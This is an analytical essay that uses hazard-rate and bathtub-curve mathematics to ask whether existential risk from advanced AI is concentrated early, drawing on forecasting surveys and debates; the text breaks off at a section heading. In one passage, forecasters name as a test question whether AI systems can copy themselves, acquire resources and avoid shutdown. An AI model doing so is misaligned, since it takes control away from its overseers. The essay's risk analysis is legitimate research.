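# Is the hazard from advanced AI front-loaded, and what would show it

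## Hazard rates and the bathtub curve

Reliability engineers study how likely a thing is to fail, why it fails, and when in its life it is likely to fail. A new car may break down in its first month because someone at the factory left a bolt loose. A car of any age may run over a nail. An old car breaks down because its parts have worn out. An owner who mistakes one of these causes for another will take the wrong precaution.

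People who study the dangers of advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most cognitive work, disagree about how the danger will change over time. Some expect a dangerous period of years or decades after the first such systems arrive, followed by lasting safety if the world gets through it. Others expect the danger to last as long as people use the systems, or to grow as the systems become more capable. The first view likens advanced AI to a risky operation, which is no longer a threat once the patient has survived it, while the second likens it to living below a dam, where the danger returns every year and increases if the dam is ageing. We can state both views exactly using the mathematics that engineers and insurers developed to study machine failures and human deaths.

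### The hazard rate and the chance of survival

The hazard rate, written h(t), is the chance of failure per unit of time at age t, given that no failure has happened yet. Few people die at 105 because few live that long, but the hazard rate at that age is high because anyone who reaches it has a high chance of dying within the year. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the rate to a speedometer reading, which holds for one instant and may be different at the next. The chapter traces reliability methods to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed them to set premiums. The rate can be estimated by counting failures. If 1,000 pumps are running at the start of their thirteenth month and five of them stop during it, the hazard rate for that month is about 0.5%.

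A plot of the hazard rate against time is a hazard curve. The area under the curve from the start up to time t is the cumulative hazard, H(t), and the probability of surviving to time t follows from it:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of surviving many short steps. If we divide the period into such steps, the chance of surviving each one is 1 minus the hazard rate times the length of the step, and the chance of surviving all of them is the product. As the steps shrink, that product approaches e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, or the area under the hazard curve. A steady hazard of 1% a year for 20 years gives a cumulative hazard of 0.2 and a survival probability of e^(−0.2), or 82%. Cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. At H = 1 the chance of survival is 37%, and at H = 3 it is 5%.

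The probability of survival depends only on the area under the hazard curve, so curves with very different shapes can carry the same total risk. A hazard of 5% a year for four years and a hazard of 0.1% a year for two centuries both add up to 0.2, which means an 18% chance of not surviving. But the danger comes at different times, which affects how much warning people have and what they can do about it.

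### Three regions and their causes

The bathtub curve is a hazard curve that falls early, stays level for a long time, and then rises. NIST reports that engineers have repeatedly drawn this shape from the failure records of mechanical and electronic parts, though how often real equipment follows it is disputed. The curve describes a population of units, not a single unit.

Each region of the curve has its own physical cause. *The Bathtub Curve and Product Failure Behavior* (Wilkins, 2002) attributes early failures to "defects and blunders", such as flawed material, design mistakes and assembly errors. The hazard rate falls as the defective units fail and drop out. The level region comes from accidents that are equally likely to strike old and new units. Wilkins gives the example of memory chips, in which a cosmic ray or an alpha particle can flip a stored bit at any time. A power-line surge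 is another such accident. The rising region comes from wear-out, as when metal fatigues or a bearing runs out of lubricant. All three causes operate at the same time. If they are independent, their hazard rates add, so the bathtub curve is the sum of a falling curve, a flat one and a rising one.

The regions of the curve have no fixed length. NIST puts the early period at several weeks to a few months for a typical product. Wilkins, who spent his career on reliability at Hewlett-Packard, defines it as the time over which the failure rate is falling, and says it may last for years. In his model of a complex chip, just over 2% of units fail in the first year and about 3% within ten years. The failure rate looks flat in the later years, but defects present at the start still cause about 95% of the failures over the decade. Wear-out can also begin within a few months of first use. An early period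 of danger can therefore last for years, and a rate that looks level may still be falling slowly.

A period of constant hazard is also a poor guide to what follows it. Manufacturers often quote a "mean time between failures", which is the inverse of the hazard rate in the flat region. Wilkins gives the example of a product rated at 3.5 million hours, or 400 years. The figure correctly implies that about 0.25% of units fail in a year of constant use, but none will last 400 years because they will wear out long before then. He advises never projecting a failure rate beyond the period over which it was measured.

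In *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003) argue that practical hazard functions are unlikely to be falling at the very start of life, and advise caution about quality-control methods that assume they are. One reason for caution is that a population that mixes good and bad units can show a falling hazard rate even when no unit is improving.

### The Weibull model

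To compare shapes it helps to have one formula that can produce all of them. The usual choice is the Weibull model, in which the cumulative hazard is a power of time:

H(t) = (t/c)^k

The scale parameter c is the age at which the cumulative hazard reaches 1, and by then 63% of units have failed. The shape parameter k determines whether the hazard rate falls, stays constant or rises with age. The rate is the slope of the cumulative hazard, h(t) = (k/c)(t/c)^(k−1), so doubling a unit's age multiplies its hazard rate by 2^(k−1). Each doubling of age lowers the rate by about 30% when k = 0.5, leaves it unchanged when k = 1, and doubles it when k = 2.

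NIST illustrates the formula with car fuel pumps that have k = 1.5 and c = 8,000 hours of use. A pump that runs 800 hours a year has run 4,000 hours after five years. The cumulative hazard is then (0.5)^1.5, or 0.35, and about 30% of the pumps have failed. Wilkins reports values of k between 0.2 and 0.6 for advanced semiconductor chips in their early-life period. The model is popular mostly because it fits many kinds of data, but it also has some theoretical backing. When a thing fails as soon as the weakest of its many parts or processes gives way, the time to failure tends towards a Weibull distribution. The hazard rate of a single Weibull distribution can only rise, only fall or stay constant, so it can describe any one region of the bathtub but not the whole curve.

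Suppose three hazard curves differ only in k. Each gives a 20% chance of failure within the first 20 years, which means a cumulative hazard of 0.223 at year 20.

| Shape | Hazard rate per year at year 1 | At year 20 | At year 200 | Survival to year 20 | To year 100 | To year 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 (falling) | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| k = 1 (level) | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
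| k = 2 (rising) | 0.1% | 2.2% | 22% | 80% | 0.4% | about 2 in 10 billion |

Year 200 is ten times as far off as year 20, so the cumulative hazard by then is 0.223 times 10^k, which is 0.71, 2.23 and 22.3 for k = 0.5, 1 and 2. Two people could therefore agree that the chance of disaster in the next 20 years is one in five, while one puts the chance over the next 200 years at about half and the other thinks disaster is almost certain.

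The curves also differ within the first 20 years. The first year accounts for more than a fifth of the 20-year cumulative hazard when k = 0.5, but only 0.25% when k = 2, so someone watching a rising hazard would see almost nothing happen at first.

### Why a falling hazard is not enough

The chance of survival can fall towards zero even if the hazard rate keeps falling. In the top row of the table, where k = 0.5, the chance of survival is 49% at year 200, 11% at year 2,000 and below 0.1% at year 20,000. It goes to zero because the total area under the hazard curve grows without bound. The chance of surviving indefinitely is positive only if that area is finite.

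A hazard that declines like 1/t falls faster than the one in the table and still fails this test. The area under 1/t between any age and twice that age is always 0.69, so half of the remaining survivors fail each time their age doubles. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), a paper on things whose expected future lengthens as they age, describes this case, in which something of age t0 has a one-in-three chance of reaching three times that age and a one-in-four chance of reaching four times. It always has an even chance of lasting as long again, but it eventually fails. Cook (2012), in *the lindy effect*, uses a hazard of the form c/t to describe how real technologies go out of use.

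Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, calculates how fast the hazard has to fall. Suppose it is 1% in the first year and shrinks as the inverse square of the year number, to a quarter of that in year two and a ninth in year three. The hazards then add up to only 1.64 times the first year's, and the chance of ever failing is about 1.6%. If each year's hazard is instead a fixed fraction b of the previous year's, the total hazard over an infinite future equals that of 1/(1−b) years at the starting level, which Eubanks calls the years at risk. This is 2.5 years if the hazard falls by 40% a year and 100 years if it falls by 1% a year. In the slower case, a starting hazard of 1% gives a 63% chance of eventual failure, even though the yearly hazard approaches zero.

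If the hazard rate drops steeply but then settles at any constant level above zero, the area under the curve is infinite and eventual failure is certain, just as when the rate declines too slowly. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this rule to human civilisation, where failure is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The paper uses the same survival formula as engineers do, and concludes that catastrophe is avoidable only if the world is on course to keep growing safer. In one of its examples, protective measures cut the hazard in proportion to (1+t)^(−2), while technology raises it in proportion to (1+t)^a. The area is finite if a is below 1, but if a = 1.5 the area is infinite and the chance of long-run survival is zero, even though the hazard rate keeps falling towards zero.

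"Certain failure" in this sense can be a very long way off. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and declines like 1/t, the chance of surviving a million years is still about 87%. Natural dangers also keep the total risk from falling to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave them out of their model, citing an estimate that they threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below one in 870,000 per year, which adds up to about 1% in 10,000 years. The finite-area condition therefore determines whether there is any chance of surviving forever, but the chance of surviving to a given date depends on the area under the hazard curve up to that date.

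### Failing once and failing repeatedly

All of this applies to things that can fail only once, such as light bulbs. A car, a power station or a website can be repaired and then break down again. NIST reserves the term "hazard rate" for the first failure of something that won't be repaired. For repairable systems, it uses the rate of occurrence of failures, which is the average number of breakdowns per unit of time. That rate can also fall, stay level or rise with age. A repair may leave the system as good as new, better or worse.

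The same cumulative hazard means very different things depending on whether a system can be repaired. On the level curve in the table, cumulative hazard reaches 2.23 at year 200. A system that cannot be repaired has an 11% chance of still being intact then. One that is restored after each breakdown, but otherwise unchanged, should break down 2.23 times on average over the two centuries, which would be a very good record. On the rising curve, the repairable system should need about 22 repairs, and the other will almost certainly have failed.

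Civilisation is like the light bulb because an existential catastrophe is by definition a failure that cannot be repaired, so the hazard rate and the survival formula apply to it. Engineers learn the hazard rate by counting failures among many similar units, but there is only one civilisation and it has not failed, so any hazard rate for it has to rest on argument and indirect evidence. Civilisation also has no spares. Eubanks shows how much spares help, using the example of data stored on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in any year. An owner who adds one independent copy every year, and rebuilds whatever fails, has a 29% chance of keeping the data for ever. This result no longer holds if any constant risk, such as a comet, threatens all the copies at once. A civilisation that cannot copy itself has to survive by foreseeing and avoiding dangers, and it has to keep getting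 better at doing so.

Deployed AI products, like cars, can fail, be repaired and return to service. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) distinguishes an AI system's hardware, which mostly yields one-off failure times, from its software, which yields recurring failures. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) models the reliability of self-driving test cars by how often they leave autonomous mode, adjusted for miles driven. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 high-severity incidents in cloud systems that run language models and examines which remedies worked most often, which makes sense only if service resumes after an incident. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a repair can mean retraining the model or tightening the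 rules on what it may do, and use is measured in miles, hours of work or calls to other software, depending on the system.

Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents, systems that act through software tools, are benign and a few are catastrophic. A catastrophe for civilisation could begin as one incident in a product's long series of failures. People can measure the rate of failures across the whole series, but the rate of such catastrophes may follow a different curve.

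### Burn-in and maintenance

Engineers reduce early-life failures through burn-in, which means running every unit before anyone depends on it so that the defective ones fail in the factory. For the chip model described above, Wilkins calculates that the equivalent of three years' running before sale would cut failures over the customer's first ten years from about 3% to about 0.6%. Higher temperature and voltage can speed up a chip's ageing a thousandfold or more, so tens of hours in a test chamber can replace one to five years of use. Wilkins still considers burn-in second best, because finding the cause of a defect and designing it out is usually cheaper and more reliable. Screening every unit makes sense mainly for the most advanced chips, where some flaws can't be prevented.

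Burn-in reduces later failures only when the hazard is falling. In Wilkins's second case, an assembly fails at a steady 1% a year. With or without three years of burn-in, about 9.5% of the units fail in the following ten years. When the hazard is rising, burn-in does harm because it uses up part of the unit's life. For the curves in the table, longer survival means a lower risk of future failure when k = 0.5 and a higher risk when k = 2. Among units that have survived 20 years, the chance of failing in the next 20 is 9% for k = 0.5, 20% for k = 1 and 49% for k = 2.

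Maintenance reduces wear-out failures. Wilkins gives the example of aircraft, whose relays, generators, engine parts and hydraulic components mechanics replace on a schedule, usually before they fail. This lets an aircraft fly safely for decades on parts that last months or years. Replacement works because the new part is less likely to fail than the old one. In the flat region of the curve, a new part is no less likely to fail than a working old one, so replacing it gains nothing. Lowering a constant hazard requires a change of design, such as adding error-correcting codes so that a computer can tolerate bits flipped by cosmic rays.

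Burn-in also requires spare units and tolerable failures. Civilisation has no second copy to run in advance, so any burn-in has to be done on the AI systems themselves, before people rely on them. In the burn-in that Pan and colleagues describe, testers multiply the number of tasks, feed the system corrupted or hostile inputs, and break the tools it depends on, to expose within days the failures that ordinary use would reveal later. The results hold only for the configuration tested. When a developer changes the model, its data or its tools, the evidence for the affected parts may no longer be valid, and those parts have to be tested again.

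## What it means for AI hazard to be front-loaded

The hazard from advanced AI is front-loaded if most of the cumulative hazard over a stated horizon falls in a short first period. People who agree that advanced AI is a danger to get through rather than a danger to live with may still have very different hazard curves in mind. To check whether the hazard is front-loaded, we have to specify which event counts as a failure, what the clock measures, when it starts and how far ahead the horizon lies. Changing any of these can make a front-loaded hazard look persistent.

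### Event, clock, start and horizon

The event is usually existential catastrophe, but much of the debate concerns lesser harms, which have their own hazard curves. Probability estimates vary widely with the event chosen. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, the public and people with strong forecasting records. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe in which AI causes more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years, the median was 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Estimates also differ among the worst outcomes. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), put human extinction at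 perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

Whether the hazard is front-loaded depends on whether it is measured against calendar years, amount of use or level of capability. Suppose every million AI tasks bring the same small risk, and use doubles every year. The hazard per task is then constant, but the hazard per year doubles annually. Or suppose each new generation of AI brings the same risk, and the gap between generations grows from six months to two years. The hazard per generation is then constant, but the hazard per year falls by three quarters. Most of the dispute about AI is about calendar years, so this report uses them below unless otherwise stated.

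The starting point is the arrival of the first advanced AI, and nobody knows that date to within a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when a commercial system will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. These dates may be too late. The panel's median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours of human work, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

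If we measure time from 2026 and advanced AI arrives in 2050, the whole dangerous period comes after the first 20 years. A hazard that is front-loaded from the arrival of advanced AI would then appear to start low and rise.

### The front-loaded share

Once the event, the clock and the starting point are fixed, a single number describes how front-loaded a hazard is. Let T be the length of the first period and L the horizon. The front-loaded share is

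H(T)/H(L)

or the part of the cumulative hazard over L years that falls in the first T years. A level hazard has a share of T/L, so with T = 20 and L = 200 it scores 10%. Any share above that means that the hazard is higher on average in the first period than over the whole horizon, and a share above 50% means that most of the danger comes early.

Each curve below has a 20% chance of catastrophe in the first 20 years. The first three are the Weibull curves from the previous section. The others have a 20% risk spread over the transition, followed by a constant yearly hazard.

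| Hazard curve | Chance of catastrophe within 200 years | Front-loaded share |
|---|---|---|
| Rising (k = 2) | almost 100% | 1% |
| Level (k = 1) | 89% | 10% |
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 51% | 32% |
| 20% transition risk, then 1% a year | 87% | 11% |
| 20% transition risk, then 0.1% a year | 33% | 55% |
| 20% transition risk, then 0.01% a year | 21% | 93% |

A falling hazard can still leave most of the danger for later. The curve with k = 0.5 falls throughout, but 68% of its hazard over two centuries comes after year 20. A Weibull curve puts more than half of its hazard in the first tenth of the horizon only if k is below about 0.3. For Wilkins's semiconductor chips, with k between 0.2 and 0.6, that share would range from 63% down to 25%.

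The last three rows have the same dangerous transition but differ in the hazard that remains afterwards. If the risk in the first 20 years is 20%, the hazard over the remaining 180 years has to average less than about one in 800 a year for most of the 200-year hazard to come early. Someone who argues that AI hazard is front-loaded therefore needs evidence about the world after the transition as well as evidence that the transition is dangerous.

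If some constant hazard remains after the transition, the transition's share of the total hazard falls as the horizon lengthens. With a remaining hazard of 0.01% a year, the share is 93% over 200 years, 69% over 1,000 and 18% over 10,000. Two people who accept the same hazard curve can therefore disagree about whether it is front-loaded if one is considering the next 200 years and the other the next 10,000.

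Forecasters usually give probabilities, which must be converted to hazard before we can work out what share of it comes early. If p is the chance of catastrophe by some date, the cumulative hazard by that date is −ln(1 − p). On the level curve, the first 20 years hold 10% of the hazard but 22% of the 200-year probability of catastrophe, because later hazard adds to the probability only if no catastrophe has already happened. When the total risk is small, the two percentages are almost the same.

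### Near, large and sudden dangers

A danger can be near without being front-loaded. In the institute's 2026 survey, both experts and superforecasters (the institute's term for people with outstanding forecasting records) estimated that if the harm event described above happens, there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance it will come by 2035. A constant hazard of about 4% a year, starting in mid-2026, gives nearly the same dates, late 2030 and late 2035, and produces the experts' 62% probability of the event by 2050. The first event is likely to come early because the hazard is high, and nothing in the forecasts indicates that the hazard will fall afterwards.

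A front-loaded hazard is also not necessarily large. If the transition carries a risk of one in 500 and every later year a risk of one in a million, the front-loaded share over 200 years is 92%, though the total risk is tiny. A constant hazard of 5% a year makes catastrophe practically certain within 200 years, but its front-loaded share is only 10%.

The hazard curve describes when a catastrophe is likely to happen, not how quickly it unfolds. Asteroids strike suddenly, but the chance of a strike is about the same every year. A slow loss of human control would count as an early failure if humanity lost its prospects for good in year 15, even if the consequences were not obvious until year 90. Slow catastrophes are harder to date, though, and a careless choice of date can put the hazard in the wrong part of the curve.

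### State risks, transition risks and the time of perils

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between state risks, which come from being in a condition, and step risks (also known as transition risks), which come from moving to a new one. A state risk accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike. If nobody can deflect an asteroid, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The total risk of a transition does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

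On a hazard curve, a constant state risk is a flat line and a transition risk is a hump. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) treats the creation of superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) as a transition risk. McAleese expects total existential risk to stop rising soon afterwards, because either an existential catastrophe has happened or an AI with the right goals can prevent any other. The second possibility is a separate claim about the world after the transition, because a dangerous transition can still be followed by a state risk of 1% a year, as in the fourth row of the table.

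Delaying the transition to advanced AI can change the size of the risk as well as its timing. McAleese guesses that superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point.

*Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he thought the state risks of waiting for superintelligence were low compared with the risk of creating it. That comparison concerns the years before the transition and does not address how much danger will remain afterward.

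The time of perils is the broader hypothesis that existential risk from all causes is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021) and hoped that humanity would survive its most dangerous period and spread through the galaxy. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), starts the dangerous period with the atomic bomb. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord compared this period to walking along a narrow ledge and said he expects humanity never to face a more dangerous time.

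Parfit thought people might need a few centuries to become able to live independently of the Earth. If the hazard stayed level for 300 years and then vanished, he would be right about the time of perils, but only 10% of the hazard in the first 200 years would fall in the first 20. AI hazard could also fall quickly while engineered pandemics kept the total risk high. AI hazard would then be front-loaded, but the time of perils would continue.

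### Raising a sail, and nuclear weapons

In an online debate about the time of perils, one participant used the example of a sailor falling off a boat to distinguish state risk from transition risk. The sailor faces a state risk of slipping overboard at any moment, and a transition risk of falling in while putting up the sail, which only has to be done once. He suggested that much of the danger this century comes from the chance that people will rush to put the sail up.

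In his example, raising the sail carries a 50% risk of falling in, the rest of the voyage is safe, and nobody knows when the attempt will come. He put the chance of an attempt in the next century at one in three, using a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. If that century passes without an attempt, the chance falls to one in four for the following century, then one in five, and so on. The risk of falling in is then about 17% in the next century and still about 0.01% in a century 10,000 years from now.

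All of this hazard falls within the transition, but the date of the transition is so uncertain that the first century holds only about 34% of the hazard over the next 1,000 years. If we count from the start of the transition instead, the first century holds practically 100%. A forecast in which the risk per century falls gently can therefore come from someone who is sure that the danger will be brief and will not recur, but unsure when it will begin.

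Another participant replied that the comparison fails for nuclear weapons. Their invention was a transition, but the danger never ended and has since risen and fallen with international politics. He asked why AI should be different. He also pointed out that society is always in transition, so calling something a transition gives no reason to expect safety afterward. The first participant agreed that nuclear risk is mostly a state risk, but thought most AI risk was not. He conceded that the sail was only a way of describing the claim, and added that a freak wave can wash a sailor overboard during the attempt, which is a state risk within a transition and increases if the attempt is slower.

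Nuclear weapons illustrate how far the yearly risk must fall after a transition for the hazard to be front-loaded. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of nuclear war was 1% for the 45 years after 1945 and has been a third of that since. If it stayed at that lower level, 53% of the hazard over the 200 years to 2145 would still come after the first 45 years.

A third participant argued that nuclear risk does look like a transition risk over a longer period, because the area that existing arsenals could destroy has shrunk and a richer world can cope better with the aftermath. He put the current risk of human extinction from nuclear weapons at about six in a trillion per year. That figure does not contradict the second participant, because the chance of a nuclear war can persist while the chance that it kills everyone falls to almost nothing. Anyone making a claim about "nuclear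 risk" therefore has to specify which of the two they mean.

### What forecasters expect

The clearest evidence that informed people disagree about the shape of the hazard comes from an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Both groups read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the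 median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups hardly changed their forecasts. At the end, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned. The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included the loss of half the world's population and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median forecast for that set was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

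The two pairs of figures describe different outcomes, so dividing the first by the second does not show what share of the danger each group puts before 2100. The division gives half for the concerned group and 0.4% for the sceptics, but someone can think a miserable future far more likely than extinction and still expect the same timing for both. The institute also asked when the broader outcomes would occur. The table gives the median answers and the average yearly hazard that each implies, treating the periods as successive chances of a first failure.

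| Period | Concerned: probability | Concerned: hazard per year | Sceptics: probability | Sceptics: hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |

About 87% of the concerned group's hazard over the 1,000 years falls before 2100, compared with about 16% of the sceptics'. A level hazard would put 8% there. The sceptics expect most of the danger after 2100, but their hazard is not level either, since the implied rate rises slightly in the next century and then drops by about three quarters. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other. The sceptics' medians add up to 110% when we include the 70% chance that none of the outcomes occurs. Many participants in both groups also said they had little confidence in forecasts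 of such distant events.

Part of the disagreement may be about which date to measure front-loading from. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said never. If we measure from that point, both groups might expect a few dangerous decades followed by safety, with the sceptics expecting them 405 years later. The sceptics' last period runs from 2200 to 3023, so their answers don't show whether they expect the danger to cluster around 2450.

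The hazard looks different when time is measured from the arrival of powerful AI. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics expected a long delay between that point and AI's dominance, because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to deploy the systems widely. They expect the hazard to persist for centuries after powerful AI arrives. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that both groups are worried about AI but have "strong disagreements about the timing of that concern".

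Neither side has a better forecasting record so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found them about equally accurate overall. Participants in the 2023 project did not expect to settle their dispute soon. The best question they found that would have an answer by 2030 was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

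The 2026 survey provides another estimate of the hazard curve's shape, from a panel that the institute did not select for disagreement. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause more than a tenth of humanity to die within a five-year period. In a scenario where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The implied hazard is about 0.21% a year from 2030 to 2050 and 0.11% a year from 2050 to 2100. The first 20 years hold 43% of the hazard between 2030 and 2100, compared with 29% if the hazard were constant.

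So the median expert forecasts a modest fall in the hazard. If the hazard stayed at 0.11% a year after 2100, only about 17% of the hazard over 200 years would come in the first 20. If it instead dropped to almost nothing after 2100, the share would stay close to 43%. The survey stopped at 2100, so the experts' answers are consistent with either outcome.

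## Why average risk can fall when nothing becomes safer

A group's failure rate can fall even if no member becomes safer, because the members most likely to fail tend to fail first. Statisticians call these differences in risk heterogeneity. The same arithmetic applies to someone who doesn't know how dangerous the world is, and it can make a constant hazard look front-loaded.

### Air conditioners and convicts

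Records from the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of Boeing 720 airliners seemed to show a failure rate that fell the longer a system had been running. Frank Proschan explained why in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a 1963 paper reprinted in *Technometrics* in 2000. He found that each aircraft had a constant failure rate, but the rate differed between aircraft. The fall appeared only when he pooled the records. A system that had run for a long time without a breakdown probably belonged to an aircraft with a low failure rate, so it was less likely to break down in the next hour.

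This happens whenever units with different constant hazards are pooled. If h̄ is the average hazard among the units still working, then

dh̄/dt = −Var(h)

where Var(h) is the variance of their hazard rates. The more the units differ, the faster the average falls, and it stops falling only when the surviving units are all alike.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes the same effect in human populations. Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out, and this can happen even if none of them reforms. Suppose that 80% of them have a constant 6% chance of reoffending in each period and the other 20% have a constant 1% chance. The average hazard among those still out starts at 5% and falls to 1.4% after 75 periods, because most of the high-risk group have gone back to prison.

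A mixture can also produce the whole bathtub curve. In another of their examples, half the devices are "lemons" with a high constant hazard, and the other half are sound but slowly wearing out. The combined hazard falls while the lemons fail, then rises as the sound devices age. Anyone who stopped watching early would see only the fall, even though no device was getting safer and half were getting worse.

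AI agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but here too the reason may just be that they fail the harder tasks early, so the tasks still running are mostly easier ones.

### Uncertainty about a single world

Civilisation has no fleet whose weaker members can drop out, but people don't know how dangerous their world is, and each possibility they consider plays the part of one aircraft. Suppose there are two, with even odds. In the dangerous world, advanced AI brings a constant 5% yearly hazard of existential catastrophe. In the safer world, the hazard is a constant 0.1%. After t years of survival, the probability of being in the dangerous world is

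e^(−0.05t) / (e^(−0.05t) + e^(−0.001t))

and the average hazard weights the two rates by their current probabilities.

| Years survived | Probability of the dangerous world | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.55% |
| 20 | 27% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.14% |

The average hazard falls by about 95% in a century, even though the hazard in each world stays constant. Ord writes that in such cases the change is "in the observer, not in the object being observed."

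The average curve is much more front-loaded than either of the two curves it combines. Over 200 years, 44% of its cumulative hazard comes in the first 20, compared with 10% in each world separately. Someone who is certain that the hazard is constant, but unsure how high it is, will therefore forecast that most of the danger comes fairly early.

This makes forecasts hard to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert forecasts for the scenario of rapid progress were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which implied that the annual hazard fell by about half after 2050. An expert could give the same answers without expecting the danger to decline. A 12% chance that the world faces a constant hazard of 2.1% a year after 2030, and an 88% chance that it faces none, would add about 4 percentage points to the 2030 figure by 2050 and 9 by 2100, matching the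 median forecasts. The survey had no question on whether people expected the world to become safer or only expected to learn how safe it was.

The average can fall even while every possible world becomes more dangerous. Suppose the hazard in both worlds of the example grows by 1% a year, so that 5% becomes 5.05% in the second year. The average hazard still falls for about 80 years, to roughly 0.25%, before it starts to rise. It falls at first because each year of survival makes the more dangerous world less likely, which lowers the average by more than the growing hazards raise it.

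### The gamma form and the Lindy effect

Most people's uncertainty covers a range of hazards, not just two. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe it. Its two parameters, a and b, set the probability density of a hazard rate h in proportion to h^(a−1) e^(−bh), and the average hazard is a/b. The chance of surviving t years at hazard h is e^(−ht). Multiplying the density by that chance gives h^(a−1) e^(−(b+t)h), which is the same distribution with b + t in place of b. The average hazard after t years of survival is therefore

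a/(b + t)

The parameter a measures how firm the initial belief is. With a = 1 and b = 40, the average starts at 2.5% and falls to 1.7% after 20 years, 1.1% after 50 and 0.7% after 100. It falls more slowly than in the two-world example because the possible worlds now include hazards such as 1%, which take longer to rule out. With a = 100 and b = 4,000, the average also starts at 2.5% but is still 2.4% after a century, because someone that sure of the hazard learns almost nothing from surviving. Ord notes that, for the same reason, one more person's survival hardly changes estimates of human mortality, which rest on millions of recorded lives.

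The formula leads to the Lindy effect, in which things that have lasted longer tend to have longer futures. When a = 1, anything that has survived t years has an even chance of surviving another b + t years. Once t is much larger than b, the median remaining life is about equal to the current age. Ord gets the same long-run result by assuming that every constant hazard between zero and some maximum is equally likely. He traces the idea to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). This chance falls as n grows because the person drawing has more evidence about what the urn contains, even though the contents haven't changed.

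Ord shows that the Lindy effect, which many people read as a sign of growing robustness, appears even when the hazard rises as a power of time, if the hazard's scale is uncertain enough. The effect eventually disappears if the hazard rises exponentially. It also fades if the hazard is certain to exceed some minimum, as in the two-world example, where the average can never fall below 0.1%.

### Why early precautions may not lower later risk

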